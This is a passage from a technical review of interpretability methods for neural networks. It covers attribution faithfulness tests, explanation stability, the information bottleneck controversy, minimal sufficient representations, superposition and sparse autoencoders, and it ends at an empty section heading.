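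These results are weaker evidence against the attributions than they seem, because they come from a retrained network rather than the one the attributions explained. Suppose two neighbouring pixels carry the same information and the original network uses only one of them. A faithful attribution will mark only that pixel, but removing it won't reduce the new network's accuracy, since that network can learn to use the other. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every redundant copy of the information is removed.

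ROAR also seems to favour smooth maps. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) used it on CIFAR-10 to test two methods that Hooker and colleagues had not tested. Removing the pixels chosen by DeepSHAP, a fast way to estimate Shapley values, did not reduce accuracy until 70% of pixels were gone. Grad-CAM, which produces smooth maps, was among the best methods, and when the researchers smoothed the maps of their own method, it did about as well.

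Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that blurring a finished map improved its ROAR score in 74 of 81 comparisons with one filter and 76 of 81 with another, even though blurring can't add any information about the network. The scores improved because losing clumped pixels hurts accuracy more than losing scattered ones. When they erased half of each bird photograph as a single random rectangle, retrained accuracy was 28%, compared with 71% when they erased the same area as scattered random pixels. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tended to remove whole objects, so these methods may owe some of their success to the shape of what they removed.

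Another complaint is that attributions mark inputs unrelated to the right answer. Suppose one sensor records a heartbeat plus electrical hum and another records only the hum. The best way to recover the heartbeat is to subtract the second reading from the first, so the second sensor gets a gradient of −1, although hum is unrelated to heartbeats. *Explainable AI needs formalization* calls such inputs suppressor variables and lists the gradient, LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients among the methods that give them non-zero scores. The second sensor's score correctly describes what the network does, but it is a serious problem for someone who wants to learn about hearts.

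### Stability under small changes

If two inputs are almost identical and get the same label, a user would expect similar explanations. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola proposed a measure of this in 2018, the local Lipschitz estimate:

L(x) = max over x′ near x of ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

Here φ(x) is the list of scores for the input x. A large L means a small step in x can change the explanation a lot. For the function x₁ × x₂ at (2, 3), L for very small steps is 1 for the gradient and about 2.5 for integrated gradients with the baseline (0, 0).

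In 2017, Ghorbani and colleagues searched for small adversarial changes to an image that distort its map. Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification*, used such attacks on class activation maps, a forerunner of Grad-CAM. They measured the correlation between the pixel rankings before and after the attack, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For an ordinary network trained on handwritten digits, the correlation was 0.907 when the attack could change each pixel by up to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. It dropped to 0.366 at 0.2 and −0.085 at 0.3. For an adversarially trained network, it was still 0.857 at 0.3.

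Since the method was the same in both cases, most of the instability must have come from the ordinary network. *Rethinking Robustness* (Kiourti, Singh and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar criticism of stability tests in general. They largely ignore how much the network's outputs differ between the two inputs, so a poor result can reflect a weakness of the network rather than of the attribution method. If the network treats two similar images differently, a faithful explanation should change as well. A method can also be very stable without explaining anything about the network, as an edge detector would be.

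Explanations also vary between networks trained on the same data. *Signal or noise?* compared networks that read electrocardiograms and differed only in their random seed. All were accurate, but their attribution maps had an average correlation of only 0.52. The attribution methods may be at fault, or the networks may have learned to use different parts of the signal.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that some of this variation is unavoidable. If two inputs are strongly correlated, two equally accurate models may differ in which one they rely on more. Any ranking that stays the same for both models must be wrong about one of them or leave the two inputs unranked. The paper concludes that no ranking of such inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

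### What scores cannot tell a user about behaviour

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for a large group of methods that includes SHAP and integrated gradients, we cannot safely infer from a positive score that raising the input will raise the output, or from a score of zero that the input has no effect. People often make these inferences. For example, a study of clinical trials cited in the paper took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on patient survival.

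The theorem covers methods that are complete and *linear*. Linear here means that if a model just adds up separate functions of each input, each input gets the score it would get on its own. There are two assumptions:

- The input can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline includes values outside the range of changes that interests the user.
- The family of possible models is rich enough to include ones that behave in any chosen way near the input and are made of straight pieces elsewhere. Networks of reasonable size that use the common "replace negatives with zero" function satisfy this.

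Now suppose a user wants to tell apart two behaviours near the input, such as rising and falling, from the score alone. The user's test has a sensitivity (the chance of detecting the second behaviour when it is present) and a specificity (the chance of not reporting it when the first is present). Both are worst cases over all the models in the family. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

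A coin flip achieves 0.5 for both, and no test based on the score can beat that trade-off.

The proof shows that for any behaviour near the input and any score, some model has that behaviour and yields that score. For example, take two models with a single input, whose value is 1 and whose baseline is 0. Model A outputs x. Model B outputs 3x up to x = 0.5 and 2 − x after that. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so completeness requires a score of 1 in both. But raising the input slightly raises A's output and lowers B's. The score depends on what the model does at the distant baseline, which may be unrelated to what it does near the input.

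A worst-case theorem may not describe how real networks behave, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. They tested whether each method could predict if raising an input would increase the output, and if the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tables, but on images every method was close to guessing. The image tests scored individual pixels, so the results may not apply to larger regions.

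The theorem leaves several options open. The gradient reliably detects whether an output is sensitive to a small enough change. All the methods work on linear models. A user can skip attribution and query the network repeatedly with altered inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 queries would detect a model's sensitivity to ten watermark pixels more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms, if there is a known limit on how steeply the output can change.

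The best defence of the reliability definition was based on forward simulation. But when a method is complete and linear, users can't predict from its scores alone even whether the output will rise or fall, unless they know more about the model.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent results fit this pattern. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) scored 116 features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. The paper then altered the features and compared the effects with the scores. For SHAP and integrated gradients, the size of the scores had a correlation of 0.26 to 0.28 with the size of the effects, but their directions were not significantly correlated. In the linear version of the experiment, the classifier's weights predicted the direction of the effects better,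 with a correlation of 0.41.

*Playing the network backward* (2026) compared several methods on images, using tests that included deletion without retraining. SmoothGrad beat both the gradient and integrated gradients on deletion, on stability and on locating the object. In the pointing game, which checks whether the highest-scored point falls on the object, SmoothGrad scored 0.79, integrated gradients 0.64 and the gradient 0.56. But SmoothGrad had done no better than random choice under ROAR. A claim that one method is more faithful than another therefore means little unless the test is specified.

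*Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) finds that a mask can pass any kind of deletion test and still misdescribe how the network produced its output. When the mask hides part of an image, the output may stay the same even though the network no longer relies on the features that originally produced it.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes a stricter definition of a faithful attribution. The scores must predict the effects of a stated set of changes to the input within a stated tolerance, and the network must have been trained to handle inputs changed in that way. The gradient fails the first condition because it describes much smaller changes than the ones people care about. Methods that blank out parts of the input fail the second. The definition usefully requires testers to name their changes in advance, but it rules out most explanations of existing networks.

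### Training a network to have good explanations

Robust networks tend to have clearer gradients, and Ganz and colleagues found that training for aligned gradients also made networks more robust. Two earlier studies tested whether good attributions also improve robustness.

Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, trained networks so that their gradients matched a target map for each image. The penalty is lower when the gradient is small and points in the same direction as the target. The best targets were SmoothGrad maps from an adversarially trained network. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy, first on unaltered images and then under an attack that could change each colour value by up to 8/255 of its range.

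| Training | Unaltered | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.00% | 0.01% |
| Penalty on gradient size only | 85.41% | 2.51% |
| Matching SmoothGrad maps from an ordinary network | 84.39% | 1.84% |
| Matching shuffled SmoothGrad maps from a robust network | 85.70% | 1.87% |
| Matching gradient maps from a robust network | 85.39% | 8.2% |
| Matching SmoothGrad maps from a robust network | 85.69% | 14.25% |
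| Adversarial training | 90.34% | 25.37% |

Shuffling the pixels of the target maps removed most of the benefit, so small gradients alone can't explain it. But maps from an ordinary network did no better than shuffled ones, so the robustness may have passed from one network to another through the maps. Noack and colleagues point out that SmoothGrad maps worked better than plain gradients from the same robust network, which suggests that the quality of the map matters too. They don't recommend the method as a defence, since it requires a network that is already robust.

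Boopathy and colleagues did not need a robust network. They penalised changes in the class activation map under attack, and they had a mathematical reason to expect this to work. Suppose an attack changes a network's label from "monkey" to "fish". A complete map for a class adds up to the score for that class, so the map must change by at least as much as the score does. For the label to flip, the monkey and fish scores must between them move by at least the original gap. The average change in the two maps is therefore at least half the gap:

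average change in the two maps ≥ ½ (monkey score − fish score)

If the original scores are 5 and 1, the maps must change by at least 2 on average, so a network whose maps can't change that much can't be fooled in this way.

On CIFAR-10, two versions of this training kept 27.0% and 29.0% accuracy under attacks of size 8/255, against 17.0% for adversarial training. Penalising changes in only the correct class's map kept 6.5%. These figures come from 200 test images, so each has a margin of error of about six percentage points. The adversarial training baseline also looks weak. Noack and colleagues' strongest adversarially trained network kept 38.4% under attacks of the same size, although they ran fewer attack steps. On handwritten digits, adversarial training did better at the attack size used in training, and the new method did better only against larger attacks.

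The inequality also limits what the result means for interpretability. Each map adds up to a class score, so keeping the maps stable keeps the scores stable. Boopathy and colleagues found a good way to train robust networks, but it works whether or not anyone can understand the maps.

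## Feature efficiency as keeping only what the task needs

A network's predictions and attribution maps can be stable even when its layers carry a lot of detail irrelevant to the task. The feature-efficiency definition rules out this irrelevant detail, which can be measured in bits using information theory.

### Measuring what a representation keeps

The entropy of a variable X, written H(X), is the uncertainty about its value. A fair coin flip has an entropy of one bit, and a choice among eight equally likely options has three. Mutual information is the average amount by which learning one variable reduces the uncertainty about another:

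I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [ p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

Here H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known, and the sum runs over all pairs of values. If X and Y are independent, their mutual information is zero.

Let X be a network's input, Y the correct label and Z the representation that a layer computes from X. Processing can't add information about the label, so the mutual information I(Z;Y) is never greater than I(X;Y). Z is *sufficient* if the two are equal, so that it carries as much information about the label as the whole input does. A sufficient representation is *minimal* if no other sufficient representation has a lower I(X;Z). A minimal sufficient representation of a photograph would hold whatever helps predict the label and as little else as possible.

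According to Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, exact minimal sufficient representations exist only for very special types of data. The information bottleneck, which Tishby and colleagues proposed in 1999, replaces the strict requirement with a trade-off:

minimise I(X;Z) − β · I(Z;Y)

One bit about the label counts as much as β bits about the input. Suppose the input X consists of two fair, independent coin flips, A and B, and the label Y is A. With β = 3, the scores are as follows.

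| What Z keeps | I(X;Z) | I(Z;Y) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both A and B | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Only A | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| Only B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The lowest score is best, so Z should keep only A. Keeping both flips is sufficient but not minimal. This result depends on β, because with β = 0.5 keeping A would score 0.5 and keeping nothing would have the lowest score.

These scores don't depend on how Z encodes the information. A representation could store B and whether A equals B, instead of A and B. It would still hold two bits about the input and one about the label, although neither stored value alone would reveal anything about A. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby treat this as an advantage because it lets them compare whole layers of different networks, but it is a serious drawback for anyone trying to read a representation.

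### Does ordinary training discard the surplus?

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby claimed that ordinary training by itself compresses the input. They trained small networks to sort 4,096 possible inputs, each a list of 12 binary values, into two classes. The neurons used the tanh function, which maps a neuron's summed input to a value between −1 and 1. To estimate mutual information, they divided that range into 30 equal bins and recorded which bin each activation fell into.

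The layers gained information about the label in the first few hundred passes through the training data, then lost information about the input over thousands more. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed the loss to randomness in training. Each training step usually estimates the error from a small random batch of examples. Once the error is small, these estimates are mostly noise, so the weights drift at random. They argued that this drift erases details the label doesn't depend on, and that this is largely why deep networks do well on new data.

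*On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (Saxe, Bansal and colleagues, 2019, updating a 2018 conference paper) disputed each of these claims. If activations can take any value in a range and the network adds no noise, the mutual information between a layer and its input is generally infinite. Grouping activations into bins makes it finite, but the network does no binning, so the result depends on the analyst's choice of bins. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) repeats a related point from Goldfeld and colleagues, that the 2017 plots show information about the binned activations, not the activations themselves.

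Saxe and colleagues explain the apparent compression with a single one-input tanh neuron whose activations are sorted into 30 bins, which can hold at most log₂ 30, or about 4.9 bits. When the neuron's weight is tiny, every activation is near zero and falls into one of a few bins. As the weight grows, the activations spread over more bins. When the weight is very large, nearly every activation is close to −1 or 1 and falls into one of the two end bins, so the measured information drops to about 1 bit. A neuron that replaces negative sums with zero has no upper limit on its activations, so its measured information keeps rising as the weight grows.

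Larger experiments gave the same contrast. When Saxe and colleagues reran the original experiment with neurons of this second type, those layers didn't compress. Tanh networks compressed even when every step used the full training set, which removes the randomness that was supposed to cause compression. Compression also didn't track accuracy on new data. Tanh networks trained on 30% of the data compressed but still overfitted, while some networks did well without compressing.

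Networks can still discard information that a task doesn't need. In one experiment, only 30 of a network's 100 inputs were relevant to the answer. The network's total information about its input showed no compression, but its information about the 70 irrelevant inputs rose at first, then fell while the network was still learning to use the relevant ones.

According to *Visualizing Information Bottleneck through Variational Inference* (2022), Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby rejected their critics' method of estimating mutual information in a reply during the conference paper's public review. The same work used a different method and found both phases in a network trained on MNIST digits. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reprints a 2018 version of the original paper, which still reports the two phases.

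The reply doesn't answer the main objection. Saxe and colleagues had also found compression in some networks, including tanh networks trained on MNIST. They argue that the problem is the noise or binning an analyst assumes, which a more accurate estimate of the information doesn't fix. For networks that only add and multiply, they fixed the noise, calculated the information exactly and still saw no compression. They also describe networks that give identical outputs but have different mutual information with the input. Measuring the surplus information in an ordinary network therefore requires choosing a level of precision first, and that choice may change how two networks rank.

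### Building the bottleneck into the network

The information becomes finite if the network is noisy. *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (Alemi, Fischer and colleagues, 2016) used this to turn the trade-off into a training objective. For each image, an encoder network computes a mean and a spread for each number in the representation, then draws the number at random from the bell curve they define. A decoder network predicts the label from the numbers drawn.

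Calculating the two mutual informations exactly is usually impractical, so Alemi and colleagues use bounds. The decoder's prediction q(y|z) replaces the true probability of each label given z, which can only underestimate the information about the label. A fixed bell curve r(z), with mean 0 and spread 1, replaces the true distribution of z over all images, which can only overestimate the information about the image. Training then minimises the average over the training examples of

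−log q(y|z) + β · KL( p(z|x) ‖ r(z) )

The first term is the usual prediction error. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the image's bell curves p(z|x) are from the fixed one. Here β multiplies the information about the image, so a larger β means more compression, the opposite of its effect in the original formula.

For a single number with mean μ and spread σ, the divergence is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²), measured in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). If every image gets a mean of 0 and a spread of 1, the divergence is zero and the number carries no information. A mean of 2 and a spread of 0.1 give a divergence of about 3.8 nats, or 5.5 bits. Training will keep the number this precise only if the gain in prediction outweighs the divergence penalty.

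The bottleneck network misclassified 1.13% of MNIST images, compared with 1.38% for an ordinary network. Results were best when the representation held roughly 10 to 100 bits about each image. Telling ten digits apart takes about 3.3 bits (log₂ 10), and errors rose sharply once β was high enough to push the information below that.

Alemi and colleagues placed the bottleneck on top of an existing ImageNet network that was 80.4% accurate. Accuracy was 80.12% when the representation held about 45 bits per image, and 78.87% when they switched off the penalty and the representation held over 10,000 bits. About 10 bits are enough to tell 1,000 equally common classes apart, so 45 is fairly close to the minimum.

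Alemi and colleagues also reported that the bottleneck made networks more robust. They altered 30 ImageNet photographs to make networks label them "soccer ball". The attack always succeeded against networks without a bottleneck, but it succeeded on only 17 of the 30 photographs against the bottleneck network and needed much larger changes to the image. In the other 13 cases, it still changed the label, but not to "soccer ball".

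Korshunova, Stutz, Alemi and colleagues (2021) concluded in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models* that earlier tests had overestimated this robustness. On MNIST, bottleneck networks scored suspiciously well against a one-step attack that could change each pixel by half its range. Changes of that size can turn every image solid grey, so no classifier should do better than guessing, and a higher score means that the attack missed the harmful changes. When Korshunova and colleagues ran a multi-step attack with smaller changes from more random starting points, accuracy fell to zero. The bottleneck had made the network's error hard to explore by following gradients, so weak attacks failed.

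Their results for CIFAR-10 photographs were less clear. Under a stronger set of attacks, ordinary networks had no robust accuracy, while networks with a related bottleneck varied widely with the random seed and reached 15.8% at best. Korshunova and colleagues left open whether bottlenecks improve robustness at all. In *Tighter Bounds on the Information Bottleneck with Application to Deep Learning*, Weingarten, Yakhini and colleagues (2024) again report significantly better robustness, using a more accurate bound. By Korshunova and colleagues' standard, any such claim needs a check that the attacks didn't just fail to find adversarial examples that exist.

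Korshunova and colleagues also built a simple task that shows how far training can fall short of a minimal representation. The sign of one input always gives the label, and reversing that sign usually takes a large change because the input is usually large. A second input is always between −1 and 1, and its sign matches the label 90% of the time. The minimal sufficient representation is a single bit, the sign of the first input, but the trained bottleneck network also relied on the second input. Changing that second input by 1 was an effective attack.

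Even a perfect bottleneck might keep fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues found faint but predictive patterns, and a sufficient representation has to include any of these that add information about the label beyond what the visible features provide.

### Counting dimensions instead of bits

Tan, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Minimal Sufficient Representations for Self-interpretable Deep Neural Networks*, define "minimal" by the number of dimensions in a representation. Their framework, DeepIn, models the label or outcome Y as

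Y ~ g(MX)

where X is the list of input variables, M is a square table of weights and g is a neural network. Each row of M defines a weighted sum of the inputs, and g receives only these sums. If M has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the sums are just the original inputs, so DeepIn can represent anything an ordinary network can.

Suppose the inputs are a patient's systolic blood pressure, diastolic blood pressure and shoe size, and the only nonzero row of M is (1, −1, 0). Then g receives a single number, the difference between the two pressures, which doctors call pulse pressure. The column for shoe size contains only zeros, so shoe size has no effect.

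Training penalizes the length of each row and column of M, which pushes entire rows and columns to zero, and deletes any that become very short. The number of remaining rows is the width of the representation, and the remaining columns correspond to the selected variables. Further penalties shrink g by removing weights and unnecessary layers.

A feature's efficiency can differ depending on whether it is measured in dimensions or bits. In the coin example, the weighted sum 2A + B takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 3, so it stores both flips in one dimension. A alone also takes one dimension but holds half the information. In DeepIn, only the penalty on columns would favour dropping B.

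Tan and colleagues prove that DeepIn finds the smallest numbers of sums, variables and network weights that still allow the best possible approximation of the true function, with probability approaching 1 as the number of training examples grows. The proof assumes that the true function is smooth, that the penalties are within a certain range, and that every relevant row, column and weight is large enough to stand out. Users can't easily check this last assumption with real data.

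They also prove that a small representation reduces the amount of data needed. Leaving aside constant and logarithmic factors, the average squared error with n examples shrinks at least as fast as

n^(−2s/(d₀ + 2s))

where d₀ is the minimal number of sums and s measures the smoothness of the function. If s = 2 and d₀ = 5, halving the error takes about 4.8 times as many examples. If d₀ were 200, the same formula would require about two quadrillion times as many.

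In a simulation with 200 inputs and a true width of 5, DeepIn found an average width of 4.36. It selected 96% of the relevant variables and only 1% of the irrelevant ones, and its prediction error was less than half that of an ordinary network. The table shows average results on real data, with prediction errors for the first two datasets (lower is better) and accuracies for the two image collections.

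| Dataset | Inputs | Width found | Variables kept | Ordinary network | DeepIn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene activity and cognitive scores | 192 | 138 | 139 | 0.431 | 0.416 |
| Comments on blog posts | 280 | 11 | 31 | 0.424 | 0.363 |
| MNIST digits | 784 | 332 | 457 | 95.8% | 97.3% |
| FashionMNIST clothing | 784 | 461 | 716 | 88.7% | 89.2% |

The blog result is impressive, since 11 sums of 31 variables are few enough to study one by one. The gene data came from only 295 people, and DeepIn's advantage over the ordinary network there is much smaller than the variation between repeated runs. For MNIST, M can still contain more than 150,000 non-zero weights, and g is another network on top of them. This may be close to the minimum size for a model of this form, but it is still too large for anyone to read.

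Tan and colleagues provide evidence that people can understand some of what DeepIn learns. When the task included only the digits 5 and 6, the pixels DeepIn marked as important for a 5 included the upper right of the digit, which is blank in a 6. The important pixels for a 6 included the lower left, which is blank in a 5. Tan and colleagues judged these pixel maps by eye and did not test whether the maps help people predict the network's outputs.

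### Minimal but unreadable

DeepIn's guarantee covers the number of sums, but not what each one means. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that M is not unique. A network that receives x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ can make the same predictions as one that receives x₁ and x₂, because g can undo the mixing. For some of their statistical tests, they choose a single version of M by convention, for example by giving every row a length of 1, but this doesn't make the sums more meaningful. They suggest that penalizing each individual entry of M could help identify what the sums mean.

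Information measured in bits has the same problem. Suppose a network must distinguish mice, elephants, teaspoons and lorries, all equally common. Two bits are enough, and they could stand for "alive" and "large". But the second bit could instead be 1 for elephants and teaspoons and 0 for mice and lorries. Both codes are sufficient and equally minimal, but only the first uses properties people have words for. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby conclude that interpreting single neurons or weights can be meaningless, because so many different networks perform almost equally well.

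Researchers call a representation *disentangled* if it separates the factors that vary in the data, so that a change in one factor, such as an object's size, changes only one number. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, prove that no method can guarantee this from unlabelled data alone. Suppose size and colour are independent and each follows a standard bell curve. Call their values a and b, and define two new factors:

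u = (a + b)/√2 and v = (a − b)/√2

Like a and b, u and v are independent and follow the same bell curve. Either pair could have generated the same collection of images, and the images provide no evidence for one pair over the other. A method that separates a from b therefore mixes u with v. The theorem extends this to any set of independent factors with a probability density, and *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that even unlimited data would not help.

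Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets with known factors, using six methods, several of them closely related to the variational bottleneck. The random seed and the settings affected disentanglement more than the choice of method did, and the good models seemed impossible to identify without access to the true factors. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that methods can still succeed in practice, but only with built-in assumptions about both the model and the data.

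The theorem covers methods that learn without labels, whereas the information bottleneck and DeepIn use labels. But a label such as "elephant" determines which information a representation should keep, not how to divide that information into features. Dividing it requires either examples in which people have marked the features or an assumption about what features are like. Sparse autoencoders, for example, rely on the assumption that only a few features are active in any one input.

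## Feature efficiency as sparse features and small circuits

Efficiency measured in bits or dimensions doesn't guarantee distinct features. Researchers who look for individual features inside a network usually hope to find that only a few are active on any one input, that each has a single meaning, and that there are few connections between them. Improving one of these properties can worsen another.

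### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

Single neurons are the obvious place to look for features. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) scored the neurons of image networks by how closely their responses matched a broad set of visual concepts, including objects, parts, textures and colours. They also tested whether random mixtures of neurons matched the concepts as well. According to the follow-up, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), the neurons were significantly more interpretable than an arbitrary set of directions.

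Many neurons don't correspond to any one concept, and researchers call these neurons polysemantic. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming terms and proper names. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) notes that some neurons in image networks clearly detect one thing, such as a curve, but that such neurons seem rare in large language models.

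Polysemantic neurons can arise in two ways. In the first, which is fairly harmless, the feature directions don't line up with individual neurons. For example, if a layer has two neurons and two features with directions (0.7, 0.7) and (0.7, −0.7), both neurons respond to both features, but an analyst can separate the features perfectly by measuring along their directions. The second is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, so their directions have to overlap. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) accordingly treats superposition and polysemantic neurons as related but distinct.

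### More features than dimensions

The simplest useful example has three features, A, B and C, in a layer with two neurons. Their directions have length 1 and point 120 degrees apart. To read a feature, the next layer multiplies each neuron's activation by the matching component of that feature's direction and adds up the products.

| Active features | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
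|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When A is active alone, the next layer can replace the negative readings with zero and recover A perfectly. When A and B are active together, each appears at half its true strength. When all three are active, they cancel out.

Whether this matters depends on how often the features are active together. If each is active on 5% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more are active together on about 0.7% of inputs, which is one in twenty of the inputs where any of them is active. If each is active half the time, two or more are active together on over half of the inputs where any of them is active.

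Elhage and colleagues showed that training alone produces this kind of arrangement. They trained small networks to store five features of differing importance in two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were often active, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon, even though a feature active on its own in a pentagon causes a false reading of about 0.31 for each of its two neighbours. Other networks arranged features in triangles, as in the example above.

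Large layers have much more room for superposition, because a space with n dimensions has only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. Elhage and colleagues suggest that real networks may be noisy imitations of much larger networks with few active parts, and they report preliminary evidence that superposition contributes to adversarial examples. They also say it is very unclear how far their toy results apply to real networks.

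If they do apply, counting dimensions is a poor way to measure interpretability. A network that packs five features into two neurons uses its dimensions more efficiently than one that stores two, but its neurons are harder to read. Elhage and colleagues prefer to count as a feature anything that a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron to, although they admit that this is slightly circular. They don't define features as properties that people understand, because a network such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, might use an important chemical structure that nobody has yet recognised.

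### Recovering the features

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo superposition. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give the standard equations for a layer with activations x:

h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D h + b_D

ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The entries of h are called latents, and there are usually many more of them than there are activations. Each column of W_D is the direction that one latent stands for, so x̂ is a weighted sum of the directions whose latents are active. Training adjusts both tables of weights and both lists of biases to minimise

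‖x − x̂‖² + λ · ‖h‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sum of the latents multiplied by a coefficient λ. The columns of W_D keep a fixed length. Otherwise the autoencoder could shrink every latent and lengthen its column to compensate, which would reduce the penalty without making the latents sparser.

The sparsity penalty makes the reconstruction less accurate. For a single feature of strength 1 and a latent that points in exactly the right direction, setting the latent to h gives a loss of (1 − h)² + λh, which is lowest at h = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the latent comes out at 0.9 instead of 1, and a feature weaker than 0.1 disappears. A larger penalty leaves fewer latents active but copies the activations less accurately. Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep a fixed number of the largest latents.

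The penalty can also favour the wrong features. In the three-feature example, when A and B are both active, their sum is a vector of length 1 that points midway between them. An autoencoder can reproduce this sum exactly either with one latent for A and one for B, with a penalty of 2λ, or with a single latent for "A and B together", with a penalty of λ.

### The shortest description instead of the fewest features

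The goal of having as few active features as possible leads to absurd results if taken literally. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could reproduce each activation with one latent. Such a dictionary would list everything the network had processed without showing how any of it was related.

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose to choose the autoencoder with the shortest total description, among those that reconstruct the activations equally well. To describe one set of activations, a sender has to say which latents are active and how strongly. If L₀ latents out of D are active and each strength takes B bits, the number of bits is at most about

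L₀ × (B + log₂ D)

A bigger dictionary usually needs fewer active latents, but each one takes more bits to identify. Ayonrinde and colleagues compare three ways to describe a layer of GPT-2, an early language model, for one token (a word or piece of a word). All three use 7 bits to record each strength.

| Description | Active entries | Size of dictionary | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 65 | 25,000 | 1,405 |
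| The activations themselves | 768 | none needed | 5,376 |
| One entry for every possible text of 128 tokens | 1 | 50,257¹²⁸ | about 2,006 |

Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits for the last row, but they seem to have multiplied the 7 bits by the 1,999 needed to pick out the entry. If the two are added, as in their formula, the autoencoder still has the shortest description, but by a much smaller margin. The autoencoder also captures only 93% of the variation in the activations, while the other two descriptions are exact.

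They add a second requirement, independent additivity, which means someone can understand each feature without knowing which others are active. A dictionary of 25,000 features has over 300 million pairs, so nobody could study the features pair by pair. The information bottleneck does not require independent additivity.

Ayonrinde and colleagues tested their criterion on MNIST digits. They trained autoencoders with different dictionary sizes and numbers of active latents, all with the same reconstruction error. When many latents were active, each stood for a dot or a small fragment. When very few were active, each looked like a whole digit from the dataset. The autoencoder with the shortest description had latents that looked like pen strokes, which several digits can share. A person would probably have chosen strokes too, but digits are a very easy case, and the team judged the results by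 eye.

The criterion also gives a rule for when to merge or split features. Suppose A and B are each present in 10% of inputs. An autoencoder can have two latents, one for each feature, or three that are never active together, for "A only", "B only" and "both". The table compares the efficiency of the two choices per input.

| How often A and B coincide | Two latents: average active | Two latents: bits | Three latents: average active | Three latents: bits |
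|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of inputs (unrelated) | 0.20 | 0.94 | 0.19 | 0.95 |
| 8% of inputs (closely related) | 0.20 | 0.94 | 0.12 | 0.69 |

Three latents always have the lower average, so a pure sparsity penalty always favours splitting. Description length favours splitting only when A and B occur together often enough for "both" to be a useful separate category.

### When one feature absorbs another

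Sparsity conflicts most with clear meanings when one concept includes another. Every bird is an animal, so an autoencoder with "animal" and "bird" latents should activate both for a bird, but it can be sparser by activating only "bird". Karvonen and colleagues call this feature absorption, a term from Chanin and others. In their example, a latent for words that start with S might activate on 95% of such words but miss an arbitrary 5%, because other latents represent those words instead. A user who looked only at examples that activate this latent would label it "starts with S" and have no reason to suspect the gaps.

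The shortest-description rule doesn't fully solve this. Suppose animals appear in 10% of inputs and birds in 5%. Separate latents for "animal" and "bird" take 0.755 bits per input if the sender describes each independently. The absorbed pair, "bird" and "animal other than a bird", takes 0.573. Ayonrinde and colleagues propose a tree-shaped dictionary in which the sender mentions birds only after saying that there is an animal. This takes 0.569 bits, and they show that it is always shorter than the absorbed pair. An ordinary autoencoder has no such tree, so its shortest description in this example is the absorbed pair, with its misleading label.

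Some features are not sparse. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) examines latents that are active on more than 10%, or even 50%, of tokens. It argues that they reflect real computations in the network, such as tracking a token's position in the text. If interpretability were defined only by how rarely features are active, these latents would make a network count as less interpretable even if their meaning were clear.

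### Testing what autoencoders find

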